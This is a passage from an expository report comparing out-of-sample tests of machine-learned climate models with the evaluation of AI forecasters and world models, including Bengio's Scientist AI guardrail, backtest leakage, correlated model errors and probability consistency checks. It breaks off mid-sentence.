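A model can be right about one variable and badly wrong about another. Bosong Zhang (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, warmed the sea by 2°C in earlier versions of three of these models. All three increased global rainfall by about the expected amount. The heaviest tropical rain increased by 3.1% per degree in ACE2, 4.5% in cBottle and 5.9% in NeuralGCM, compared with 4.6% in the physics-based model AM4. But ACE2 cooled parts of the land. In cBottle, the warming increased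 the sunlight the planet absorbed by more than it increased the heat lost to space, so λ was negative. If the sea in that model could respond, it would keep warming without limit.

Some milder tests have gone better. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) applied the conditions of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, to a learned ocean model, which reproduced regional features of the upper ocean's temperature response. The researchers chose this period because its conditions are new to the model but still within the range it learned from, so the model's success is little evidence of how it would perform for a much warmer ocean.

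### Two causes that rose together

One reason for the failures is that the sea and carbon dioxide have risen together, so the record doesn't reveal how much of the warming over land to attribute to each. Suppose the sea warmed by 0.6°C while carbon dioxide rose by 0.3 of a doubling, and land warmed by 0.9°C. Let $S$ be the sea's warming and $C$ the number of doublings. Here are two invented rules for the warming over land:

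| Rule | Warming in the record (°C) | Sea 4°C warmer, carbon dioxide unchanged (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4S + 0.2C | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| −0.1S + 3.2C | 0.9 | −0.4 |

If $C$ was always half of $S$, the rules agree for every year of the record, and no amount of such data can distinguish between them. Oreskes and colleagues described the same underdetermination in models with far less freedom to fit the wrong rule than a neural network has.

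*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in earlier versions of ACE. These versions had learned from a physics-based model, SHiELD, so the researchers could run SHiELD under any conditions to get the right answer. One version of ACE matched historical warming well when carbon dioxide rose as it did historically. When the researchers kept carbon dioxide at its 1979 level but let the sea warm as observed, that version warmed by only about 0.3°C from 1980 to 2020, because it relied too much on carbon dioxide.

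Clark and colleagues then made training data in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide varied independently. They ran SHiELD nine times, for five years each, with the sea warming by 1°C a year. Every 30 days they multiplied carbon dioxide by a random factor between a quarter and four. They trained a new version of ACE on these runs and more ordinary ones, 90 simulated years in all. The two older versions had been trained on 120 and about 132 years. With the sea 4°C warmer, the new version's typical error in air temperature was only 0.22°C relative to SHiELD. It also reproduced SHiELD's gradual response to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, while an older version had jumped almost immediately to the final state.

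This is the clearest success among these tests, and the researchers kept the test scenarios out of the training data. But observations can't supply this kind of training data, because we have no record of carbon dioxide changing at random on Earth. The new model also inherits SHiELD's errors. In one of four 1,000-year runs, it suddenly shifted to a different climate in year 506, and the researchers have not yet found out why.

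Carbon dioxide can't be the whole explanation for the failures, because the AIMIP models did not use it as an input. The organisers excluded it because a network can infer the date from its steady rise and memorise when particular El Niños happened. ACE2.1 still cooled the land when the sea warmed. The past few decades include many warm patches of ocean but no year in which every part of the sea was 4°C warmer, so a model can also fit those decades with other wrong rules.

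### What built-in physics adds

Forcing a model to conserve energy fixes the total but not how the model reaches it, and doing so helped little in Clark and colleagues' experiments. When the training data included the random runs, the constraint made no clear difference to the model's response. Without those runs, it slowed the response to quadrupled carbon dioxide, but the response was still wrong.

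A built-in correction can move an error elsewhere. After carbon dioxide quadrupled, one older version of ACE added water vapour to the air far too quickly. Its correction then balanced the water budget by cutting global rainfall by almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times the decrease in physics-based models.

The equations of motion may help more, since they are the same in any climate. High in the tropical atmosphere, winds keep the temperature nearly equal over land and sea. As the sea warms, condensing water vapour makes the air high above it warm more than the surface. Air over dry land holds less moisture and gets much less of this extra heating, so the land surface has to warm more than the sea surface for the air high above both to warm by nearly the same amount. A model with a dynamical core can reproduce the winds' effect even if its training data included no sea that warm. Bosong Zhang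 suggests that this is why NeuralGCM simulated both the extra warming over land and the strong warming high in the tropical atmosphere, although differences in training could also be responsible.

DLESyM has no dynamical core and still warmed the land more than the ocean, so built-in equations aren't strictly necessary for this result. But the way its developers handle missing sea temperatures over land may have contributed to the land warming. They fill in these values by interpolation, and in the warm runs they raised them too. Henn and colleagues doubt that differences in how models fill these gaps explain all the results.

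Built-in physics isn't enough either. NeuralGCM cooled the stratosphere too much in Bosong Zhang's test. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) divided existing data by season and region, trained 336 hybrid models and ran 1,008 tests outside the training conditions. Errors grew steadily as test conditions moved further from training conditions.

Another approach is to give the network "climate-invariant" inputs, which keep roughly the same range as the planet warms. The amount of water vapour that air can hold rises by about 7% per degree, so 4°C of warming raises it by about 31%, which may be beyond anything the network has seen. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of that maximum, changes much less, so a relation between relative humidity and clouds is more likely to hold as the climate warms than one between the amount of vapour and clouds. Landsberg and Barnes mention such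 inputs as a possible remedy for the cold bias but did not test them.

### Why forecast scores do not pick out the right model

Rodwell and Palmer tested climate models by measuring their average drift in the first six hours of a forecast. A machine-learned model is trained to minimize its errors over steps of that length, so finding a small drift in today's climate does little to explain why its forecasts work. Past warming became a tuning target for some climate models in the same way.

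Starting forecasts in a warmer climate makes them a real test again, but an ordinary accuracy score can still miss a small drift. AIFS's drift of 0.04°C a day in 2049 is 0.01°C per six hours. If the typical error of a six-hour forecast is 0.5°C, adding that drift raises it to √(0.5² + 0.01²), or 0.5001°C. Removing the drift might therefore barely improve a network's score. But the drift reaches 0.4°C after ten days, and over a season it could ruin a climate simulation.

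This weakens the seamless argument in its simplest form. Its bridging premise must be that the model forecasts well because of relations that will still hold in the new climate. For a physics-based model, that premise has some independent support, because scientists chose the equations for reasons that don't depend on the model's forecasts. A fully learned model needs other evidence, such as tests in which its inputs change in combinations absent from its training data.

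### Fitted parts in physics-based models

*A Deep Learning Earth System Model for Efficient Simulation* (2024), which introduced DLESyM, points out that physics-based models also contain fitted parts. CESM2 matched modern data well, but its cloud formulas failed the ice age test, so a good record doesn't guarantee that a physics-based model's fitted parts will work in a different climate either.

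The tests with warmer seas also treat a physics-based model as the standard, so a learned model scores worse whenever it disagrees with that model. This is reasonable for warming over land, where theory and ERA5's trends support the physics-based model, but much less so for clouds. Bosong Zhang notes that physics-based models disagree widely about how much sunlight clouds will reflect in a warmer climate, so a learned model that matched AM4 on this could still be wrong.

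The two kinds of model therefore differ in how much they depend on fitting. CESM2 uses fitted formulas within equations that hold in any climate, and its worst error was to respond too strongly. Several fully learned models got the direction of the change over land wrong.

A learned model may still be useful to a planner. The new version of ACE simulates about 775 years a day on one processor, so it could show with little computing how far internal variability might push a region's climate away from the forced response. Its forced response deserves at most as much trust as SHiELD's and covers only carbon dioxide. The model has no input for aerosols, so it can't show how cleaner air would affect the climate.

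## Carrying forecast records and past tests over to AI world models

An AI world model that answers questions about technology, medicine or politics could fail outside the conditions it learned from, as several machine-learned models of the atmosphere did when given a warmer sea. Most of these subjects have no known equations like the laws of motion that designers could build into the model, so the designers need another reason to expect good answers under new conditions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others offer one in their Scientist AI design.

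### A design that averages over theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed the Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. It would only answer questions, and its answers would be probabilities. One part, the world model, would generate causal theories that could explain the available data. The other, a neural network called the inference machine, would use those theories to calculate the probability of any answer.

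A theory $T$ gets more weight if it makes the data $D$ more probable and if it takes fewer bits to write down. If its length in bits is $\ell(T)$,

$$P(T\mid D)\propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D\mid T)$$

The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is then the weighted average over all theories:

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(y\mid x,T)$$

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one gives a 2% chance that a new chemical will cause serious harm and the other gives 40%. If the theories are equally long, they get equal weight and the average is 21%. Ordinary training could leave a network relying on only the first theory and answering 2%. If the more alarming theory is three bits longer, it gets an eighth of the other's weight, and the average falls to about 6%. A theory's length depends on the language it is written in, so the answer does too, much as estimates of ECS depend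 on the prior. How to choose that language is still an open question.

Nobody can average over every possible theory, so the inference machine learns to approximate that average, partly from examples that the world model generates. With more computing power, the approximation should improve. But the average can only include theories that the system has found. The 2025 paper compares the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, which doesn't guarantee finding them all. If the right theory is missing, the average will be wrong for the same reason as an ensemble in which every climate model lacks the same process.

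In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, was still developing that year. A generator proposes hypotheses, and an estimator assigns them probabilities. The researchers want to rewrite the training data so that each claim becomes a record of who made it. A thousand web pages saying that the Earth is flat would then be evidence about the people who write such pages, and need not make the system more likely to call the Earth flat. They also rule out any training signal that depends on the effects of a prediction, so that training can't reward the estimator for steering events.

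Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument for the estimator, which they call the Predictor. Their main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a Predictor that would cause harm by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The theorem depends on assumptions about training that they defend informally, and it does not cover errors caused only by too little data or computing. Their claims about accuracy hold only as data and computing grow without limit, and they have no finished algorithm for rewriting the training data. People would therefore still need evidence that the Predictor's long-term answers are accurate.

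One proposed use is as a guardrail that blocks risky actions or answers. If the Predictor puts the probability of harm at $p_1$ when the system releases an answer and at $p_0$ when it withholds it, the guardrail calculates

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a chosen threshold. With probabilities of 2% and 1%, Δ is 0.70. If the Predictor doubled both by mistake, Δ would be 0.71, so this purpose tolerates some errors. But if the Predictor's theories leave out the way in which the answer would do harm, Δ is zero and the guardrail lets it through. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding other, partly independent controls around the Predictor.

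### What has to carry over

Bengio and colleagues require, among other things, that every future event the Predictor may be asked about have the same causal mechanism as some past event, so that data about the past also constrain predictions about the future. They justify this by saying that causal laws, such as the laws of physics, do not change over time.

This resembles the seamless argument, in which tomorrow's thunderstorms test the formulas that also produce the storms of 2100. The comparisons with climate science are analogies, and none of them comes from LawZero or from the researchers who test AI forecasters. They can show how an argument might fail, but not how often it fails for AI systems. For an AI world model, the seamless argument would run:

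1. Record: the model's probabilities for questions that resolve within months have been reliable and more accurate than simple alternatives.
2. Bridging premise: the same learned mechanism produces its answers about the coming decades, and that mechanism will still describe the world then.
3. Conclusion: its answers about the coming decades deserve similar trust.

The premise can be false even though the laws of physics don't change. The 2025 paper explains that a system with limited computing power will favour approximate theories that take less computation, just as people use chemistry instead of quantum physics to predict how large molecules behave. Like parametrizations in climate models, such theories may work only within a certain domain. For example, a rule for how quickly companies adopt new software might do well on this year's questions but fail for a technology that changes what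 companies are for.

The system might also use different methods for short-term and long-term answers. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can average over explanatory statements proposed by a component called the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues warn that direct answers may be unreliable under unfamiliar conditions. If a Predictor answers most short-term questions directly and most long-term ones through the Explainer, a good short-term record is weak evidence that the long-term answers are reliable.

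They suggest inspecting the Explainer's statements and checking that the Predictor interprets claims consistently across different wordings and subject areas. These tests would help show whether a question keeps its intended meaning. To find out whether short-term and long-term answers share a mechanism, researchers could remove one theory and see which answers change, much as climate researchers replaced CAM2's convection trigger and repeated its forecasts. If only the short-term answers change, their record is no evidence for that theory's role in the long-term ones. If both change, the system uses the theory for both, although the theory may still fail in the future.

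A language model's good forecasting record may come from copying human forecasts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that many test questions come from websites where people have already published forecasts. On one such site, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that finds the crowd's probability can match the crowd by copying it. Its score then measures the crowd's skill, not how well the model would forecast a question that no crowd has considered. Paleka and colleagues propose scoring models on how much they improve on the crowd.

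Skill may not carry over even between similar tasks, as *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports.

A high average score can also hide failures on the questions that matter most. The accuracy argument for the Predictor assumes that, as training continues, it gets close to the exact Bayesian answer on all but a vanishing share of the questions people ask. If that share were 0.1%, and one question in a thousand concerned long-term harm, every answer about long-term harm could be badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor may be overconfident on rare questions, and compare this to established theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions. But the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* claims that people can trust such a system when it expresses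 high confidence. The formal paper's caveat is the better guide for questions about conditions unlike any in the data.

### Good scores for the wrong reasons

In Christensen and Berner's artificial climate, the linear model was reliable only because its ensemble was wide enough to cover its large errors. An AI forecaster can hedge similarly by keeping its probabilities close to how often such events usually happen.

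Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals choosing one of themselves as pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not), so lower is better.

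| Forecaster | Stated probability | Observed frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for everyone | 1% | 1% | 0.0099 |
| Five front-runners | 10% and 0.5% | 20% and 0% | 0.0085 |

The forecaster who knows nothing about the candidates and gives each the base rate is perfectly calibrated, while the more useful forecaster looks badly calibrated. Only one candidate can win, so the observed frequency among the five front-runners given 10% each must be 0% or 20%, and can never match the forecast. A single conclave is too small a sample for a reliability diagram, but the base-rate forecaster would stay calibrated over any number of conclaves of that size. The linear model's failure suggested the same remedy, comparing accuracy with that of rivals as well as checking reliability.

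The Brier score also has a weakness when the uncheckable questions are about rare disasters. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the others scores 0.125. One who has no skill on rare events but is moderately good at the others scores about 0.1, and lower is better, so someone choosing a guardrail by average score would pick the forecaster with no skill on rare events.

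Luck can also decide the ranking, because many outcomes depend on the same event. In an extreme case, the answers to 100 questions might all depend on which party wins an evenly balanced election. A model that gives 50% each time scores 0.25. A model that is certain one party will win scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, which is worse on average. But if many models enter the test, one that guessed correctly will probably come first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates.

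Christensen and Berner also warned that short forecasts reveal little about slow modes. The formula for their simplest case gives a sense of scale, though nobody has shown that societies follow it. By that formula, questions that resolve in three months would cover about 2.5% of the response of a process with a ten-year timescale, such as a workforce adapting to a new technology.

The choice of questions can narrow the test further. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting. About half came from a database of armed conflicts, and many of those were about whether the number of conflicts in a region would increase. Only 259 questions were about science and technology. A good score on this set would be weak evidence that an AI can predict the long-term effects of a new technology.

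Training a model for longer forecasts is also hard. If developers train it on past questions in random order, it may learn who won an election before it has to predict who will win the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model has already learned from events just before each question, so it practises only short-range forecasting. Weather models trained on six-hour steps have a similar limitation.

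### How answers leak into backtests

Forecasting questions take months or years to resolve, so researchers often use backtests, the equivalent of hindcasts. They ask a model to forecast from a past date and score it on what happened next. The model should use only information available at that date, but keeping later information out is difficult.

The choice of questions in a backtest can give away the answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a backtest in 2025 could include the question only if she had already died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, were easy to answer for similar reasons. Writing questions from later news reports introduces other clues. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80%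 of the yes-or-no questions right.

Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pages may well be old, but their ranking probably reflects later events.

Finally, the model's training data may include the outcome. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o's training data, and the model answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When Paleka and colleagues wrote in the prompt that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. That answer could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible meeting in October, so it doesn't prove a leak.

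Telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not work reliably. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites one study in which this instruction still left a 52% gap between simulated and true ignorance, and another in which no modern model passed the first test of whether it could forecast the economy as if from an earlier date. But extra knowledge does not always improve a model's score. In a third study the paper cites, a GPT model made better trading decisions when researchers removed company names from headlines, apparently because the names had distracted it more than they had helped.

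### Measuring a leak

Researchers usually check whether answers leaked into a model's training data by comparing its scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is uninformative. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the training data could not have contained the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the questions that resolved earlier, which would count as a sign of leakage under the usual check. They probably did better because they had more relevant and recent information about events soon after the cutoff.

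For questions that resolved before the cutoff, the observed error equals the error the model would have made without leakage minus the reduction due to leakage. An observed Brier score of 0.15 could mean that there was no leakage, or that leakage lowered the score from 0.25. Zhang and Stadie prove that more questions of the same kind can't distinguish these cases. The same underdetermination allows climate models with different sensitivities to match past warming.

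Information from outside the backtest can separate them. One of their methods uses a second model with an earlier cutoff. In this invented example of the method, "before" and "after" refer to the tested model's cutoff.

| Model | Brier score before | Brier score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Comparison model, no leakage in either period | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

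If both models lose the same amount of accuracy as questions move further ahead, 0.04 of the tested model's change comes from the added difficulty and 0.02 from leakage. Its adjusted score for the earlier questions is 0.17. If the comparison model is too weak to benefit from recent information, this method will overestimate the leakage. Another method is to check for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because accuracy should change gradually without leakage.

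Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to leading models and detected one clear leak at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five other models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. Their methods could have missed a small leak, and even a partial leak can matter. If the forecast without a leak was 40% for an event that happened, the squared error is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, reduces the error to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the reduction that would come from knowing the outcome.

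Excluding doubtful questions is simpler. *WorldReasoner* (2026) leaves out any question that was probably already open before the model's cutoff. For a Gemini model with a cutoff in January 2025, this removed 12 of 120 forecasts and changed its accuracy by less than two percentage points. But according to the paper, tests without the filter can substantially overstate the ability of models with recent cutoffs.

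### Leakage compared with tuning

Leakage and tuning both make a match with the past weaker evidence, because the known outcome helped shape the model, but leakage is worse. A tuned climate model still has to produce the past century's warming through its simulated clouds, winds and oceans, and changing a few settings can't make it reproduce every year's temperature. A language model has enough adjustable values to store many separate outcomes, so it can give the right answer without using any mechanism that would apply to an unanswered question, and the bridging premise fails.

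Steele and Werndl's argument that tuning data can still support a model is little help here. If a language model would have memorized the outcome whatever it was, it was nearly certain to answer correctly, so a correct answer provides no evidence for one account of its abilities over another.

For both kinds of model, the safest evidence comes from predictions made before the outcome. People can store an AI model's dated answers now and score them later, as Hausfather and colleagues scored climate projections from the 1970s. Conditional questions would help, such as how many people will work in an industry if a certain technology halves in price. A scorer could then separate errors about the technology's effects from errors about its price, much as implied TCR separates errors in a climate model from errors in the assumed forcing. For the slowest processes, though, this means waiting decades.

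### Models trained only on old text

Another way to prevent leakage is to train a new model only on text from before a chosen date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a family of chat models this way in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. They describe the models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how well language models can forecast, because it excludes any accuracy that comes from leaks in the training data.

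*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several other model families. Some have a separate model for each year from 2000 to 2024, with at most 4 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network). Another, Ranke-4B, has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Later text can get into the training data even when the sources are old. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", which it had learned from scanned books.

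The main difficulty is that these models are weak. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) considers Talkie, a model trained on text up to 1930, too small to forecast reliably. It adds that larger models tend to memorize more facts, so the models people most want to test are the most likely to have memorized the answers. A poor forecast from a small historical model may therefore reflect its size, and doesn't show that a larger one trained the same way would fail.

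### What could play the part of ancient climates

Ancient climates are useful tests of climate models because they involved large changes, their outcomes are approximately known, and those outcomes had little influence on how scientists built the models. Historical language models could allow a similar test. Researchers could ask a model trained on text up to 1913 how electricity, cars or aircraft would change the next 30 years, and check its long-range answers without waiting 30 years. This suggestion is based on an analogy with paleoclimate tests, and Talkie's weakness suggests that small models are not yet capable enough.

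Applying the test's result to today's language models would also require a stronger assumption than the climate test does. When researchers simulated the Eocene with CESM2, they changed the carbon dioxide, coastlines and vegetation but kept the model's code. A language model trained on text from before 1913 is a different model from one trained on today's text, even if both use the same method. Success would therefore support the training method, but people would still have to assume that the method works equally well with modern data and in a much larger model.

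CESM2's opposite errors in hot and cold climates are also a reason to test world models on contrasting cases. A world model that exaggerates the effects of every new technology would do well on a test made up only of cars, aircraft and antibiotics. Researchers would also need to include inventions that raised great hopes but came to little, such as passenger airships. They would have to find these in documents from the time, since later histories probably give more space to the successes.

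Questions about a single period of history provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions, because many of the outcomes share causes. Many outcomes between 1913 and 1946, for example, depended on the two world wars. If the errors on 20 questions have an average correlation of 0.2, those questions provide only about as much evidence as four independent ones. Using several cutoff dates and countries would help.

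Simulated worlds could supply more cases. Researchers could build an artificial economy, train a predictor on its ordinary years, and then ask it to predict what happens after a change larger than any in the training data. They would know the right answer exactly and could repeat the test as often as they liked, as Christensen and Berner did with their artificial climate. A failure would reveal a real weakness in the predictor. But the simulated economy would contain only the mechanisms its designers thought of, so a predictor that passed the test might still miss whatever they left out.

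Researchers should also hold back some dates and simulated worlds for testing. Once developers have used a failed test to repair a model, passing that test is weaker evidence, as with CESM2 after its failed ice-age test.

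## Carrying evidence from many models over to AI world models

Forecasting records and historical tests evaluate one AI model at a time. Climate scientists also learn from the differences between models. With a method called an emergent constraint, they use those differences to narrow the range of a projection that nobody can check. Researchers could try the same with language models, since there are now hundreds of them.

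### An emergent constraint on AI answers

Suppose researchers ask many AI models what share of firms will use a new technology in two years and what share of an industry's jobs will have disappeared by 2045. Models that forecast 20% adoption also forecast a 15% job loss, those that forecast 40% adoption forecast a 25% job loss, and the other models' forecasts lie close to the line between these two points. If adoption turns out to be 30% after two years, the line gives a job loss of 20%.

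| Ingredient | Snow constraint | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Many models | Dozens of climate models | Hundreds of language models |
| Something people can soon measure | Snow feedback each spring | Firms using the technology in two years |
| An answer nobody can check yet | Snow feedback over the coming century | Jobs lost by 2045 |
| A reason for the relation | Melting snow exposes darker ground in both cases | None so far |

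We still lack a reason to think that the real world lies on the line. A climate model calculates both snow feedbacks from the same simulated snow, but a language model may have picked up the relation between adoption and job losses from what people write. If writers who expect a technology to spread quickly also tend to expect large job losses, models trained on their texts will reproduce that association whether or not it is true. The models would also lie close to the line because they learned from similar texts, so the constraint would look precise. Economists could supply a theory of how adoption leads to job losses and test it on past technologies, but then most of the evidence would come from the economics.

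The closest existing relation concerns the accuracy of models, not their answers. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) plotted many models' accuracy on data like their training data against their accuracy on a different kind of data, and for a wide range of models and datasets the points lay close to a straight line. But on one set of wildlife photographs, models first trained on a large general image collection followed a different line from models trained from scratch. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data and irrelevant features can even be enough to reverse the relation, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on unfamiliar data.

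Drawing such a line requires correct answers for the unfamiliar data, and nobody has those for 2045. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that where accuracy follows a line, so does the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree. Researchers can measure agreement without the correct answers and use it to estimate accuracy on the unfamiliar data. The method would fail if models shared more of their mistakes on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, because agreement would stay high while accuracy fell.

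### How alike the errors of language models are

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right or both will be wrong on 82% of questions. Researchers therefore have to separate the mistakes that models share from the agreement that comes from both being right.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel,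 Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Even models that had nothing in common would choose the same wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But a shared mistake is equally misleading to someone who relies on agreement, whatever its cause. In a test of 15 models described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

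Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, only about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If instead both are wrong on 12% of the questions, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, about 9% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Agreement still helps, since each model alone is wrong 20% of the time, but much less than it would if their errors were independent. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise finds that combining models improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors differ.

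### Shared errors in forecasts

Shared errors are harder to measure in forecasts, because even a perfect forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance will be 30 points too low when it happens. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions. Spiro defined error as the probability minus the outcome (1 or 0) and found that different models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with noise.

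The correlation alone doesn't support that conclusion, because all three errors contain the same outcome. Consider two forecasters who independently pick every probability at random between 0 and 1, on questions where half the answers are yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random probability has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/12}=0.75$$

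These forecasters share nothing except the questions, yet their correlation is almost as high as the one Spiro found. All three models in his data overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared mistake than the correlation.

Comparing the probabilities directly avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish shared mistakes from shared knowledge. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected forecasts of 104 football matches from seven models. The forecasts were nearly identical, and the best model scored as well as the bookmakers (0.497 against 0.498, where lower is better). The models may have agreed because their forecasts were all close to the best available one.

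A more useful test is whether adding a model improves the combined forecast. For $B$ forecasts $p_b$ with average $\bar p$, and an outcome $y$,

$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac{1}{B}\sum_b(p_b-y)^2-\frac{1}{B}\sum_b(p_b-\bar p)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread. If two models give 60% and 80% to an event that happens, their squared errors average 0.10, but the squared error of their average forecast is 0.09. If both had given the same forecast, averaging them would not have reduced the error.

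Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every way of dividing five forecasts per question among five models, with at most three from any one model. Leaving Grok 4 out of the best combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because either could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was third in accuracy, but its forecasts differed more from the rest. The test used 113 questions and gave no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers.

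Models can also differ in ways unrelated to their errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models' answers to open-ended requests were 71 to 82% similar in meaning. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that such a figure means little without a baseline. According to *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), models shared much of their content but became less similar on three measures between 2024 and 2026. Many of the differences it describes are in vocabulary and in how answers open and close, and two models that differ in these ways can still make the same mistake about 2045.

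Researchers can compare models' errors only on questions with known answers. If five models agree about a technology's long-term harm, a user can't tell whether they agree because the evidence is good or because they all learned the same mistaken assumption. Choosing only the most accurate models doesn't solve this, since they tend to make the most similar mistakes.

### Rules that any set of probabilities must obey

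Climate models that share an error still have to conserve energy. Physical law also limits some answers about technology. A forecast that data centres will use more electricity than power stations can generate is wrong, even if many models agree on it. Most questions about politics or medicine have no such limit, but the probabilities that models assign to the answers must still obey the rules of probability.

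*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that puts the Democrats' chance of winning a presidential election at 60% and the Republicans' at 60%. Suppose the AI will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and the same for a Republican ticket. A trader can sell it both for $1.20. At most one party can win, so the trader pays out at most $1 and gains at least $0.20. The contradiction proves, before the election, that at least one of the two probabilities is wrong.

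Paleka and colleagues use ten rules of this kind. One compares an event with its opposite, whose probabilities must add up to 100%. Another concerns conditional probabilities:

$$P(A)\,P(B\mid A)=P(A\text{ and }B)$$

If an AI gives a 40% chance that a drug will reach the market, and a 25% chance that it will cause serious harm if it does, it must give a 10% chance that both will happen. The researchers ask the AI each question separately, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another.

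Real models often give inconsistent probabilities. On more than half of the question pairs, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the rule about opposites at least as badly as a forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked GPT-OSS-120B about the next day's return on a stock. In one particularly inconsistent case, it gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined.

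### The link between consistency and accuracy

More consistent models have generally been more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues combined their ten checks, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The conditional rule above had the strongest correlation, at 0.69 to 0.92. The rule about opposites gave a positive correlation on one set of questions and a negative one on the other. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by consistency and by accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91.

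This link probably exists partly because better models do better at most things, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. The link across models therefore doesn't show that making a given model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this by adjusting a model's answers until they no longer contradicted each other. The model became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but its consistency on other rules and its accuracy did not reliably improve.

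Consistency also varies within a single model. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models for the probability of an event in two ways. The first was a direct question. The second broke the question into cases, such as whether a news source is careful or careless, and combined the model's answers using

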